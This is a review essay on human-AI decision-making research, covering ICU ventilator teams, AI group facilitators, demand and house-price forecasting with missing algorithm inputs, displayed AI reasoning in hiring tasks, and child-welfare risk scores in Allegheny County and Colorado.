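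This is only a partial test of making an AI's knowledge visible, because the card described the AI's decision rules and sturdier aircraft as well as what it could observe. In interviews, 23 participants said it was useful to understand how the AI made decisions, and 13 said the same of its strengths and weaknesses. What the AI could observe mattered mainly to people with a technical background. That may be because the AI's sensors in the game were no better than the participant's, and the useful surprises were about its behaviour. A physician deciding whether a risk score already includes this morning's blood test has more reason to care about inputs.

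### Intensive-care teams and a familiar ventilator

Users who have worked with a system for years may not need a card. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) filmed 180 doctors and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital treating a simulated patient in teams of four. The patient had one of three life-threatening conditions, such as septic shock. The "AI agent" was an automatic ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient's oxygen levels, carbon dioxide and breathing effort. Everyone had used this ventilator model for at least six months, and for nearly three years on average.

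The researchers counted how often people asked a colleague for information and how often they looked something up on the ventilator. They then split the 45 teams at the median of a clinical performance score. Per 20 minutes, the higher-performing teams asked colleagues about 22 times and consulted the ventilator about 16 times, compared with about 18 and 19 times for the lower-performing teams. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the researchers could infer little about how well a team treated the patient from how much it consulted the AI.

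The teams differed more in what they did next. Bienefeld and colleagues calculated how often one behaviour directly followed another, compared with chance. In the table, a score above 1.96 means the second behaviour followed significantly more often than expected, and a score below −1.96 means it did so significantly less often.

| What came next | After the ventilator, higher-performing teams | After the ventilator, lower-performing teams | After a colleague, higher-performing teams | After a colleague, lower-performing teams |
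|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new hypothesis about the diagnosis | 3.01 | 1.55 | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| A doubt or contradiction | 5.09 | 0.87 | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In the better teams, looking at the ventilator often led someone to suggest a diagnosis or challenge what the team was doing. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to contradict a colleague when the evidence comes from a machine.

However, the evidence that better and worse teams differ is stronger for doubts than for new hypotheses. A rough test is to divide the gap between two scores by the square root of 2, assuming the two sets of teams produced similar numbers of events. This gives about 3.0 for doubts, well above the usual 5% significance threshold of 1.96, but only 1.0 for new hypotheses. The negative scores for colleagues may also be partly an artefact of the method, which uses only the very next event. A string of quick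 questions to a colleague would lower the score even if it ended in a good idea.

Bienefeld and colleagues point out that an observational study cannot establish cause. A team that already suspects a collapsed lung has a reason to check the ventilator and then speak up, and it would probably do well anyway.

The study also cannot show how much it helps a team to know what the AI knows, because everyone was familiar with the ventilator. The researchers defined a consultation as a search for information by someone who knew that the ventilator had it. If nobody searched for a piece of data because nobody knew it was there, the videos would not show that. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* warns that an AI system's data may never come up if people do not know to ask for it. A fairer test would compare these teams with others that were new to the ventilator or had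 only read its manual.

### Facilitators with no facts about the options

Another approach is to give the AI no information that people need to ask about. Córdova and colleagues tested a facilitator in their faculty hiring task that had none of the candidates' ratings, and groups still chose the right candidate more often with it than without it.

Participants were probably unaware of how little information the facilitator had. The instructions that Córdova and colleagues describe told participants that members might have different information and that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. They don't mention telling participants what the facilitator knew. The facilitator's prompt instructed it never to say which information was private and which was public. When it argued for another candidate, a participant could not easily tell whether its reasons came from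 the chat or from a file that only the facilitator had.

The facilitator had some metaknowledge. The version that wrote to the whole group had a list of which attributes each member could see, such as teaching and mentorship for one person and funding for another, but not the ratings themselves. The private version had the same kind of list for the one person it helped. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum gave much the same information to everyone in their groups, whereas here the facilitator had it and could not pass it on. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* suggests that AI systems could track expertise and tell collaborators who knows what. Researchers could easily test this by letting the same facilitator announce, "Participant 2 can see the funding ratings."

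It is not obvious how the facilitator helped. Córdova and colleagues worked out how many members of each group had seen enough by the end to justify choosing the right candidate. All three members had seen enough in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator, and nine of those 15 groups chose correctly. The number of groups in which all three had seen enough rose to 19 with the shared facilitator and fell to 12 with the private one.

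These counts give a rough estimate of how accurate groups with a facilitator would have been if they had turned what they knew into correct votes at the same rates as groups without one. Accuracy would have risen from 32.6% to about 36% with the shared facilitator and stayed at about 32% with the private one. Actual accuracy was 56.5% with either facilitator. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from groups with a facilitator agreeing on the right candidate more often than groups without one that had seen similar facts, though some of these rates come from only a handful of groups.

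One explanation Córdova and colleagues offer is that the facilitator made facts that went against a participant's first choice more convincing by repeating them. If so, it may have been supplying social validation for facts that only one person had read. But it could not independently confirm those facts, because all its information about the candidates came from the participants. Telling participants this would have given them a more accurate picture of the facilitator, but it might also have made the facilitator less persuasive, which could have lowered accuracy in this experiment. In a group where someone had misread a rating, the same false confirmation would do harm.

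The experiment by Alsobay and colleagues had a less encouraging result: an AI facilitator got groups to share more facts but did not improve their decisions. Besides the groups that got a message or no help, 70 groups had a facilitator running on GPT-4o and 70 had a human one. Neither kind of facilitator had any facts about the cities. Participants learned whether their facilitator was a person or an AI, but the instructions described in the paper do not include what it knew. Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the AI-facilitated groups, compared with 39% of the groups without help.

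| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People per group | 3 | 5 |
| What each member's own facts favoured | A different candidate for each member | The same wrong city for all |
| When the AI wrote to the group | When a message seemed likely to help | Every 90 seconds, or when asked |
| Instructed to argue the other side | Yes | No |
| What counted as a correct decision | A unanimous vote | A majority |
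| Correct without a facilitator | 32.6% | 31% |
| Correct with an AI facilitator | 56.5% | 23% |

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval for the AI facilitator's effect in the city experiment runs from −23 to +6 percentage points, which excludes a gain as large as the one Córdova and colleagues found.

The members' first preferences may explain much of the gap. In the faculty task, one member's facts pointed to the right candidate from the start, so each group probably had someone to argue for that candidate. In the city task, everyone's facts pointed to the same wrong city. The groups that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied hardly ever recovered from such a start. A group in that position would seem to need a challenge to its early consensus most, but the AI in the city task had no instruction to offer one.

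Missing facts only partly explained the groups' wrong choices. Alsobay and colleagues added up the good and bad points that each group had mentioned. By that count, the right city should have won in 60% of the groups without help and 63% of those with the AI facilitator, about two to three times as often as it did. Points about the city that everyone had favoured at first were more strongly linked to the final choice than points about the right city. A more complete list of who knew what might not have corrected that.

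A facilitator can also hinder a group's decisions. For a master's thesis in Taiwan, *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, Hsu (2026) added an AI agent to group chats in which three people had a hidden profile to solve. One version asked members for information, another combined what they had said, a third did both, and a fourth stayed silent. Groups with the silent agent made the most accurate decisions and felt most in control of them. The version that only asked questions drew out more unshared facts, but it increased members' mental load and lowered the quality of their decisions. The version that did both partly offset these drawbacks. Members found the version that only combined information helpful, but it did not get them to share more.

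Some members favoured the right option from the outset, and Hsu lists their influence as one of the study's limitations, so it is hard to say how much the agent's design explains the ranking. Still, the thesis and the city experiment together suggest that the success in the faculty task depended on particular features of the facilitator or the task, so an AI that asks people for facts will not reliably improve their decisions.

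None of these three experiments compared people who knew what information the facilitator had with people who didn't, so they cannot show whether it helps to tell teams what an AI knows. They show what can happen when knowing this matters less, because the AI has no facts of its own that could overlap with anyone's. The murder mystery experiment directly tests whether it helps to know what each member knows, but only among people. The model card experiment tests this for an AI, but the card also includes other information about the AI.

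A facilitator of this kind can help a team only if its members already have the facts they need between them. It could have helped the pairs in the hiring experiment combine their two sheets. It could not replace an AI system that holds years of records nobody on the team has read. With such a system, people have to combine its information with their own, so they still have to work out which facts it lacks.

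## Forecasters told which facts an algorithm lacks

A retailer's demand planner gets a software forecast for every product and sometimes has information that the software lacks, such as that a competitor across the road is about to close. Forecasting is a good way to study how people use such private information, because each prediction is a number that researchers can compare with the right answer. It also lets them study one person working alone, with nobody to persuade or to confirm a fact, so a poor result reflects how that person combined her own information with the algorithm's.

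According to Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, people tend to combine the two by taking a weighted average:

final forecast = w × algorithm's forecast + (1 − w) × own forecast.

Here w is the weight on the algorithm, between 0 and 1. Averaging is often sensible because the errors in two forecasts partly cancel. But it is a mistake to use the same w for every product, whether or not the person has valuable private information about it. The researchers call this mistake naive advice weighting.

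### What a constant weight costs

A hypothetical planner always uses w = 0.5. The algorithm predicts sales of 100 units, but she knows that a promotion missing from its data will add 40, so the correct forecast is 140. Her own forecast is 150. Her final forecast is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 150 = 125, which is further from 140 than her own forecast was. For the next product, she has no private information. The algorithm correctly predicts 100 and she predicts 90, so her final forecast is 95, which is less accurate than the algorithm's.

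Both errors follow from one formula. Suppose the algorithm is right except for what it lacks. Let p be the true effect of the planner's private information and e the ordinary error in her own forecast, so that her forecast equals the algorithm's plus p plus e. Her final forecast then misses by

(1 − w)e − wp.

With the promotion, the miss is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −15. Without it, p is zero and the miss is 0.5 × (−10) = −5. A higher w removes more of her ordinary error but also more of the promotion's effect, so no single weight suits both products.

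The table gives the average size of the error under several strategies, assuming her own forecast is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low.

| How she sets the final forecast | Algorithm lacks a promotion | Algorithm lacks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Her own forecast only | 10 | 10 |
| Half and half | 20 | 5 |
| The algorithm's forecast only | 40 | 0 |
| Her own if there is a promotion, otherwise the algorithm's | 10 | 0 |
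| The algorithm's, plus 40 if there is a promotion | 0 | 0 |

If half of her products have a promotion, averaging the two forecasts gives a loss of 12.5 units per product, which is more than the 10 she would lose by ignoring the algorithm. Switching between the forecasts reduces the loss to 5. Starting from the algorithm's forecast and adding only the promotion's effect does better still, because it leaves out her ordinary error. The zero losses for this strategy make it look better than it would be in practice, because they are calculated on the assumption that she estimates the promotion's effect correctly and that the algorithm makes no other mistakes. If the algorithm did make other mistakes, some averaging would make sense even for products she knows nothing special about.

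The two better strategies require the planner to know whether the algorithm's data include the promotion. If they do, it predicts 140, and adding 40 makes her forecast 40 too high. If they don't and she adds nothing, her forecast is 40 too low. A planner who can't tell might reasonably add 20 and be off by 20 either way. Some of what looks like naive weighting could therefore be caution about unknown inputs. If so, telling people what the inputs are should reduce it.

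### Demand forecasts with a list of inputs

In their first experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people online to predict demand for 20 products while looking at an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to give the algorithm a constant weight, so they stuck too closely to it when their private information was valuable and strayed too far from it when it wasn't. This habit raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. That increase is relative to predictions made without the habit, so it does not mean that they would have done better without an algorithm.

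The next experiment tested feature transparency, which means telling participants which inputs the algorithm used but not how it turned them into a prediction. Prediction error fell by 25%, and participants got better at judging how to depart from the algorithm's prediction. This is more direct evidence for disclosing inputs than the model card study by Bowers and colleagues, because the card in that study covered more than inputs.

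A final experiment added advice on how to use private information. In *The Indispensable Human in the Age of AI*, Balakrishnan describes the advice as a nudge to start from the algorithm's prediction and change it only to account for information the algorithm lacks. This is the strategy in the last row of the table above. She reports that the nudge cut error by 21% beyond what feature transparency achieved alone. The research paper reports a 34% reduction for the same experiment.

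Those two figures probably have different baselines. If the 34% compares the nudge with no help at all, error fell from a baseline of 100 to 66. The 21% would then be measured from about 84, the error with feature transparency alone. Transparency would therefore have cut error by about 16% in this experiment, somewhat less than the 25% in the one before. If so, the list of inputs and the advice on using it contributed about equally. Caution about unknown inputs also could not fully explain naive weighting, because people who knew the inputs still had a good deal to gain from being more systematic.

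Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) reached a similar remedy from theory in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*. They considered firms that feed human judgment into an algorithm instead of letting people overrule it. Such firms usually ask a person for a complete forecast. They proposed asking only how much the algorithm should adjust for information it doesn't use, and proved that this question is better because human judgment contains random error. The planner's complete forecast would include her ordinary error e as well as the effect of the promotion, while an answer of "add 40" leaves e out. She can give that answer only if she knows what the algorithm already uses.

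Real planners also have to turn a vague impression into a number. *The Indispensable Human* gives the example of a fashion manager who notices a trend on social media that the company's forecasting system has no data on. She may be sure it will raise sales but have no idea whether by 40 units or 400. Flicker's work on this problem, summarised in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, starts from the observation that managers with a real insight often order the wrong amount of stock. Flicker's method uses their forecast instead, corrects it for bias and calculates the order from the result. In eight experiments, some of which gave people images or sounds as their private information, this method consistently outperformed both managers' own orders and algorithms working alone.

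The same introduction describes some evidence that people have information worth adding. In a large field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues at a US car parts chain, letting people adjust the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. The products that benefited most included those with little sales history, for which the algorithm had the least data. But the experiment did not test whether people intervene better when they know the algorithm's inputs.

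A list of an algorithm's inputs also doesn't show which cases are unlike its training data. The algorithm may have every input it needs for such a case and still predict badly, because it has learned from few cases like it. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) expected people to make adjustments that were too similar for familiar and unfamiliar cases, which they call naive adjusting. Someone who stops using constant weights and follows the advice to adjust could therefore make much the same mistake, by adjusting every prediction by about the same amount.

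### Reminders that did not improve house-price predictions

Holstein and colleagues ran a comparable experiment and found no reliable gain in accuracy. They recruited 664 people in the United States, many of whom had browsed homes online, and asked them to predict the sale prices of 24 houses in Ames, Iowa, without naming the town. For each house, everyone saw a table of eight facts and a model's predicted price. Everyone earned $6, and the most accurate tenth earned $6 more.

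The model used only five of the eight facts. The researchers had removed the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the house's materials and finish, which lowered its accuracy from 81% to 70%. They also chose the houses so that the missing facts would raise a full model's prediction for half of them and lower it for the rest. That way, nobody could succeed by always guessing higher than the model.

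One group of participants got no notice that the algorithm lacked any facts. Before the first house, a second group saw a notice naming the three missing facts. The third group saw the same notice and, with every house, a reminder that highlighted the three facts in yellow and suggested taking them into account. Participants trained on the first 12 houses, seeing the real price after each prediction, and got no feedback on the 12 test houses.

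On the test houses, people's predictions in every group were closer to the sale price than the model's, by an average of $17,466 with no notice, $15,560 with the initial notice alone and $20,226 with constant reminders. Neither type of notice made a statistically significant difference to overall accuracy. Constant reminders may have helped slightly. The estimate is a reduction in error of 0.03 standard deviations, with a rough 95% interval from a reduction of 0.07 to an increase of 0.01. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the analysis allowed for differences between houses but apparently not between people, each of whom made 12 predictions.

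Constant reminders changed what people did. Without them, people with a lot of experience browsing homes tended to rely on their own judgment. One who got no reminders wrote that the model seemed completely off and stopped paying attention to it after training. Among experienced people who got constant reminders, the model's price and the three missing facts together explained far more of the variation in predictions. One described assuming that the model had treated each house as average on bathrooms and finish, then adjusting the price up or down from there. This resembles the adjusting strategy that worked in the demand experiment. Less experienced people who got constant reminders gave more weight to the rating of materials and finish, the most useful of the missing facts.

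Less experienced people who saw only the initial notice made larger errors than similar people who got no notice, so the notice by itself seems to have harmed their predictions. Holstein and colleagues suspect that it made them trust the model less without showing them how to use it better, and that reminders about specific facts limited people's scepticism. In support of this, these less experienced people predicted higher prices on average, even though the missing facts should have pushed half of the prices down. They may have taken the notice as a reason to raise their predictions in general, as in naive adjusting. But the finding of harm is fragile because it is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance and is one of six comparisons in an analysis that probably understates the uncertainty.

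### Why a list of inputs helped in one task and not the other

The feedback in the house-price experiment probably partly explains why a notice about the facts the model lacked made little difference. Seeing the real price in twelve rounds was enough for people to notice that the model tended to be wrong about houses with an unusual number of bathrooms or an unusually good finish. In their written comments, 80% of participants across the three groups mentioned using at least one of the facts that the model lacked. If most people who got no notice were already using the right facts, a notice could add little. It might be more useful to a hotline worker screening reports of child abuse, who has hundreds of facts available and no quick way to learn whether a judgment was right.

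The two tasks also posed different problems. In the demand experiments, private information was valuable for some predictions and not for others, so forecasters mainly had to work out which predictions it would improve. A list of the algorithm's inputs helps a great deal with that. In the house-price task, the model lacked the same three facts about every house, and everyone could see them. The harder problem was estimating how much those facts affected the price, and knowing that the model ignores bathrooms doesn't help people estimate what a second bathroom is worth in Ames.

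The yellow highlighting marked all three facts the same way, but they were not equally worth adding to the model. Each predicted prices well by itself. Adding the finish rating raised the model's accuracy by about six percentage points, and adding the bathroom count raised it by nearly five more, while adding the type of heating raised it by less than one. The model already had most of the information in the heating type, because its inputs included other facts that tend to go with it, such as the age of the house.

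The same overlap affects how much to adjust, even for a useful fact. The participant who assumed that the model treated each house as average was slightly wrong. A model that knows when a house was built has in effect already guessed its finish, so a person should adjust only for the difference between the real finish and the one that the model's inputs would lead her to expect:

adjustment = value of one point × (actual rating − rating expected from the model's inputs).

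A forecaster can know exactly which input a model lacks and still adjust its estimate by the wrong amount. Suppose a model prices houses using their age but not their quality of finish, and each point of finish is worth $10,000. The average house in town scores 5, houses as new as this one average 7, and this one scores 8. The right adjustment is to add $10,000, because the house is one point better than the model's inputs suggest. A forecaster who compares it with the average house in town will add $30,000, counting twice the two points that the model's price already reflects through the house's age.

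Holstein and colleagues looked for this double counting and didn't find it, but their check was weak because 10 of the 12 training houses had the same type of heating, so people could easily learn to ignore it. Less experienced participants who saw the notice about heating tried to use it during training but had stopped by the test phase. Only 4% of all participants said they took heating into account. The researchers point out that overlap is often impossible to check outside the laboratory, since a fact is usually missing from a model because nobody recorded it.

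These explanations are plausible, but Holstein and colleagues proposed them after seeing the results and offer them only as hypotheses for later work. The house-price experiment did not vary how much feedback people got or how many facts they had to read.

They also suggest that reminders might help more when a case has too many facts to scan. But a longer list of missing facts would be harder to use, and a simulation in Guo and Spiess's *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that showing people fewer facts may be better. In their model, the algorithm picks a few facts about each case to show to a person, who then makes an estimate without a recommendation from the algorithm. In a simulation using survey data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the simulated person's losses by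 more than half, compared with showing the same facts for every home. Choosing facts this way also led to smaller losses than showing all 43, because some facts push an estimate in the wrong direction.

Part of that advantage is unrealistic because the simulated algorithm chooses what to show using each home's complete record, apparently including the price. No real tool would have that record. But the principle still applies to reminders about missing inputs. An interface could highlight the bathroom count only for houses where it is surprising given the inputs the model does have, rather than highlighting bathrooms, heating and finish every time.

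### Showing the reasoning instead of the inputs

Many AI products now display the model's reasoning along with its answer. The reasoning shows how the recommendation follows from the facts the system had, but it can be sound on those facts and still leave out one that would reverse the conclusion. A list of inputs lets people work out what is missing, although it can look less transparent than displayed reasoning.

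Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested how seeing an AI's reasoning affects people who already know what information the AI lacks. The 752 participants acted as hiring managers. They studied ten past decisions, then judged 40 candidates with advice on each from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 candidates, the participant and the AI had the same information, ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience. For the last 20, the participant also had a rating for personality fit, and the experimenters told everyone that the AI did not have it.

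Personality fit counted most in the formula that determined the right answers, with one point worth as much as one and a half points of education. The researchers designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people who lacked this rating and less accurate than people who had it. Participants should therefore have relied on the AI at first and been much more willing to overrule it later. They made a first decision alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final one. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct answer and got no feedback during the task.

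A third of the participants saw only the recommendation, after a short wait. The rest also saw either one paragraph of reasoning or a longer text with three separate arguments, which appeared word by word as in a commercial chatbot.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that matched the AI's, without the personality rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
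| Final decisions that matched the AI's, with the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy once people had the rating, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Showing the algorithm's reasoning increased agreement most when participants had a good reason to disagree. It raised agreement by one or two percentage points in the first half, when participants and the algorithm had the same facts, and by about four points once participants had an extra fact. Part of that difference may be because agreement was already high in the first half. Longer reasoning did not clearly increase agreement, although research on persuasion had suggested that longer arguments would be more convincing.

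"Crowds out" in the paper's title is a strong phrase for an effect of this size. People in all three groups used the personality rating and became much more accurate when they got it. Those who saw reasoning gained two or three points less, or about half a correct decision over 20 candidates. Even that may overstate how much private information they neglected. The gain is the change in accuracy from the first half of the task to the second, and Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was a good idea. That higher starting point would make the gain smaller even if people used the personality rating just as well.

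The text that participants read was also more one-sided than real model output. Gemini's raw reasoning was too long to show, so the researchers had a language model rewrite it. They told this model to give three reasons supporting the final decision in the long version, and to make the decision clear and unambiguous in the short one. Raw reasoning often contains doubts and changes of direction. The researchers say such signs of uncertainty might help people judge an AI, but the rewriting would have removed most of them.

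Two of the ten past candidates had identical ratings, 3 for education and 2 for experience, but only one got the job, so education and experience clearly did not settle the outcome. In the paper's printed example, the AI turns down a candidate rated 1 for education and 3 for experience, mainly because the firm had rejected someone better educated with the same experience. The AI could have mentioned the identical pair and said that other factors might matter, but it did neither. A stronger model would have lacked the same information, although it might have been more likely to point this out.

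The experiment does not measure how much it helped to tell people that the AI lacked the personality rating, because everyone was told. Among people who saw no reasoning, agreement fell by 11 points between the two halves, but they got the new rating and learned that the AI lacked it at the same time. The experiment does show that a person can know exactly which fact an AI lacks and still give its advice too much weight after reading a fluent argument for it. In the demand experiments, too, people did better when the list of inputs came with advice on how to use their private information.

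The form of the AI's output made that harder in the hiring task. A demand planner can start from a forecast of 100 and add 40, but a hiring manager who reads "do not hire" has no number to adjust and can't tell how close the candidate came to a "hire". If the AI had shown a score, she could have worked out whether a personality rating of 5 was enough to change the result.

Chen and colleagues suggest that future systems could let users interrupt the AI's reasoning to ask whether it has considered something they know, or could ask users for their own information before making a recommendation. Both ideas depend on people recognising which of their facts the AI lacks, which the hiring managers in this experiment didn't have to do because the experimenters told them.

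## Child protection teams and a risk score

Unlike those hiring managers, child protection workers often have to guess which facts their AI system lacks. When a teacher or relative calls a hotline about a child, a screener writes down the allegation, looks up the family in public records and helps decide whether to send an investigator. A child may die if the screener misses a danger, and an unnecessary investigation can traumatize a family. In some US counties, the screener also gets a risk score from a model that uses the family's records but little or nothing of what the caller said.

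In principle, the model and the screener should complement each other well. The model can combine hundreds of entries about every child and adult on a report, which a screener has no time to do, and the screener has heard the call. But she can only combine what she heard with the score sensibly if she knows what information the score already includes.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced one of the best-known of these models, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in August 2016. It gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based mainly on the chance that the county will place a child outside the home within two years. A call screener recommends whether to "screen in" the report, or send it for investigation, and a supervisor decides. A supervisor who wants to screen out a report with a score of 18 or more must use an override process. According to the county's human services department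 (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), screeners can always treat the score as one part of a broader judgement of risk.

Since 2018, the model's inputs have included one piece of information from the call, the broad type of allegation (such as "neglect" or "caregiver substance abuse"). The screener picks the type from a fixed list. The inputs do not include the details of the allegation or anything about the caller's possible motives.

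### What screeners believed the score contained

In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in the Allegheny office, which had used the tool for nearly five years. Most of them knew very little about what data it relied on. They remembered some training on how to run the score, but few recalled being told its inputs. The screen displayed only a number or a message about mandatory screening. One screener asked the interviewer what went into the score, and another compared using it to religious faith.

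The county publishes technical documents about the tool on the web, but it deliberately told its own workers little about it. The tool's designers and administrators feared that workers who knew the inputs would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

So the workers investigated the tool themselves. They bet on a family's score before running it, and they discussed surprising results across the open office. Some ran the score with a relative left off the report, then added the relative and ran it again. This was reasonable, but they could only make small changes, because the model uses the saved record and larger changes would have made that record inaccurate. The results could also be baffling. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 on a second run, although the inputs appeared unchanged.

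Kawakami and colleagues compared workers' beliefs with the published description of the model. Many were right, at least in part.

| What workers tended to believe | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More past reports about a family raise the score | It did give past reports positive weight |
| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | Largely true |
| More people on the report raise the score | True of parents, alleged perpetrators and victims, but more children lowered it |
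| A history of mental health treatment raises the score | Substance abuse raised it slightly, and neurotic disorders lowered it slightly |
| Public assistance raises the score | It stopped using welfare records in November 2018 |
| The current allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | It had used the broad type of allegation since 2018 |

The mistaken beliefs could distort decisions. A common objection to such tools is that they treat poverty as a sign of danger, because public agencies hold more records on poor families. One supervisor shared this concern, believing that public assistance raised scores. Someone who believes this may discount a poor family's high score to be fair, even though the model no longer uses welfare records. The belief had been reasonable, since the tool did use them when it launched. Metaknowledge can go out of date, and workers who learn about a model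 by trial and error cannot easily notice when its developers remove an input.

A screener who thinks the score ignores the allegation will double count it, as described earlier, by adding the full weight of "caregiver substance abuse" to a score that already partly reflects it. While a researcher watched, one screener said that allegations had no effect on the score, then reran an old case with new allegations of substance abuse and neglect and saw the score go up.

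Another worker knew that the type of allegation affected the score, and avoided selecting too many types when doing so seemed likely to raise it unfairly. This is close to the behaviour the county feared, and keeping workers uninformed had not prevented it.

Workers had better reason to disagree with the score when they knew facts that no database had. In one case, a high score seemed to come mainly from the records of a child's father. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the workers overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller's concerns involved a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no information about the visit, and the workers screened the report in. Screeners also looked out for "retaliation reports", in which separated parents keep reporting each other. Each report adds to the family's history and can raise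 the next score, whatever is happening to the child.

A worker can disagree with the score without knowing anything the model lacks. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who said that a prison term ten years ago had nothing to do with the present. Such a model may already have prison records, so the worker may have been disagreeing about how much this one mattered. Discounting it makes sense if the model treats old and recent prison terms alike, but if the model already gives old ones less weight, the worker is discounting the record a second time.

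Better information about the inputs would not remove every obstacle, because a worker could know exactly what the model lacked and still follow its score. Several workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure not to disagree with the score too often, because an analytics team reviewed how many mandatory screen-ins they had overridden. Some said they had followed a high score against their own judgement. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation, but then changed one from "screen out" to "screen in" in front of a researcher when the score was high but below the mandatory level.

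Workers said they wanted to see more of how the tool arrived at a score. In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues showed 12 workers from the same office ideas for redesigning the tool. One sketch listed the main factors behind a score next to factors the model could not consider. Six of the eight workers who saw it found it helpful. A supervisor said it would give them better grounds to override a score if the top factors had little relevance to the case. Another sketch let workers add or remove factors and see how the score changed. All eight who saw it liked the idea, which would be a safer version of the experiments they were already doing.

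They also wanted the details behind each factor, not just its name. One screener pointed out that "the mother's fourth referral" could mean four reports of the same trivial incident, so she would need to know what the reports said. They were reacting only to drawings, and liking a display does not mean that it improves decisions. Holstein and colleagues tested reminders about missing facts using house prices, and the reminders did not reliably make people more accurate.

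### When the displayed score was wrong

For part of the tool's first year and a half, faulty database queries sometimes gave the model a zero where the records had a real entry, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to show how workers responded. The study covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, up to December 2017. It excluded reports that the county had to investigate by law and reports about families with an open investigation.

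Workers' decisions followed the corrected scores more closely than the displayed scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of the reports that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the others. Among reports that should have triggered the mandatory screen-in rule, workers screened in roughly the same share however low the displayed score was.

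The later investigations suggest that these were good decisions. Among screened-in reports in the same range of displayed scores, investigators opened a child welfare case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

Scores that were too high were harder to catch. Workers screened in 66% of the reports the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked as mandatory by mistake. Below the highest range, they seem to have treated reports with inflated scores much like reports that correctly received the same score.

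These results could have occurred without anyone noticing an error. Workers could separately open the family's records, which had the correct entries, and many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A worker who read the records and ignored the score would also have made choices that matched the corrected score better than the displayed one.

But decisions did change when the tool arrived. The overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%, while the rate for reports whose corrected score called for mandatory screening rose from 58% to 71%. The displayed score made so little difference to these reports that the rise seems, oddly, to have extended even to those with a displayed score that was far too low. Perhaps the tool made workers read histories more carefully in general, or perhaps the reports affected by the fault differed in some other way.

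The recalculated score is also a flawed standard, because some inputs, such as the identity of the alleged perpetrator, can change as a case develops. If a worker screened a report in, the investigation that followed could add damaging details to the family's file and so raise the recalculated score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores much less than the false zeros did.

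A list of the model's inputs would not have exposed the fault to workers. The list would have correctly included past reports, but the model had received a zero for this family. Workers would have had to see the values themselves, such as "past reports: 0" for a family with a thick file. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that such a display might have helped workers detect the fault. They also warn that workers might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records, making them more likely to miss children in danger.

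Workers could look up some of the same information the model used, which let them make good decisions when the model's copy was wrong. A screener with only the call and the score would have had less information.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies did not measure whether the tool made children safer. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested this for a similar tool in a randomised trial that ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022.

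In this county, teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to go through new reports. Someone read out the allegation, team members looked up the family's history, and one typed notes into a shared document. For families assigned to the tool, the team could then look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child, based on the chance of removal from home within two years. The tool displayed no score for the other families. The team then talked until it reached a unanimous decision, and it was not required to investigate at any score.

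The trial included 4,681 children, who appeared on 2,832 reports. It assigned children by household, so siblings were normally in the same group. When the tool was available, teams wrote down a score for 73% of the children. The rate of use was probably higher, since a note-taker could forget to record the score.

| | Without the tool | Estimated effect of the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions for injury, per 100 children | 16.6 | 3.4 fewer (21%) | 0.068 |
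| Index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment | 0 (the reference point) | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% on that index | 1.5% | 0.9 percentage points fewer (60%) | 0.004 |
| Children with any hospital visit | 41% | No detectable change | – |
| Children investigated | About 30% | No detectable change | – |

The 21% fall in injury admissions is an imprecise estimate, with a rough 95% confidence interval from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. The combined index gives somewhat stronger evidence, and all six of its components point towards less harm. The researchers had chosen the components in advance but not the method of combining them, and they had not registered the analysis of the worst 1%. Hospital visits are also an indirect measure, since most injured children have not suffered abuse.

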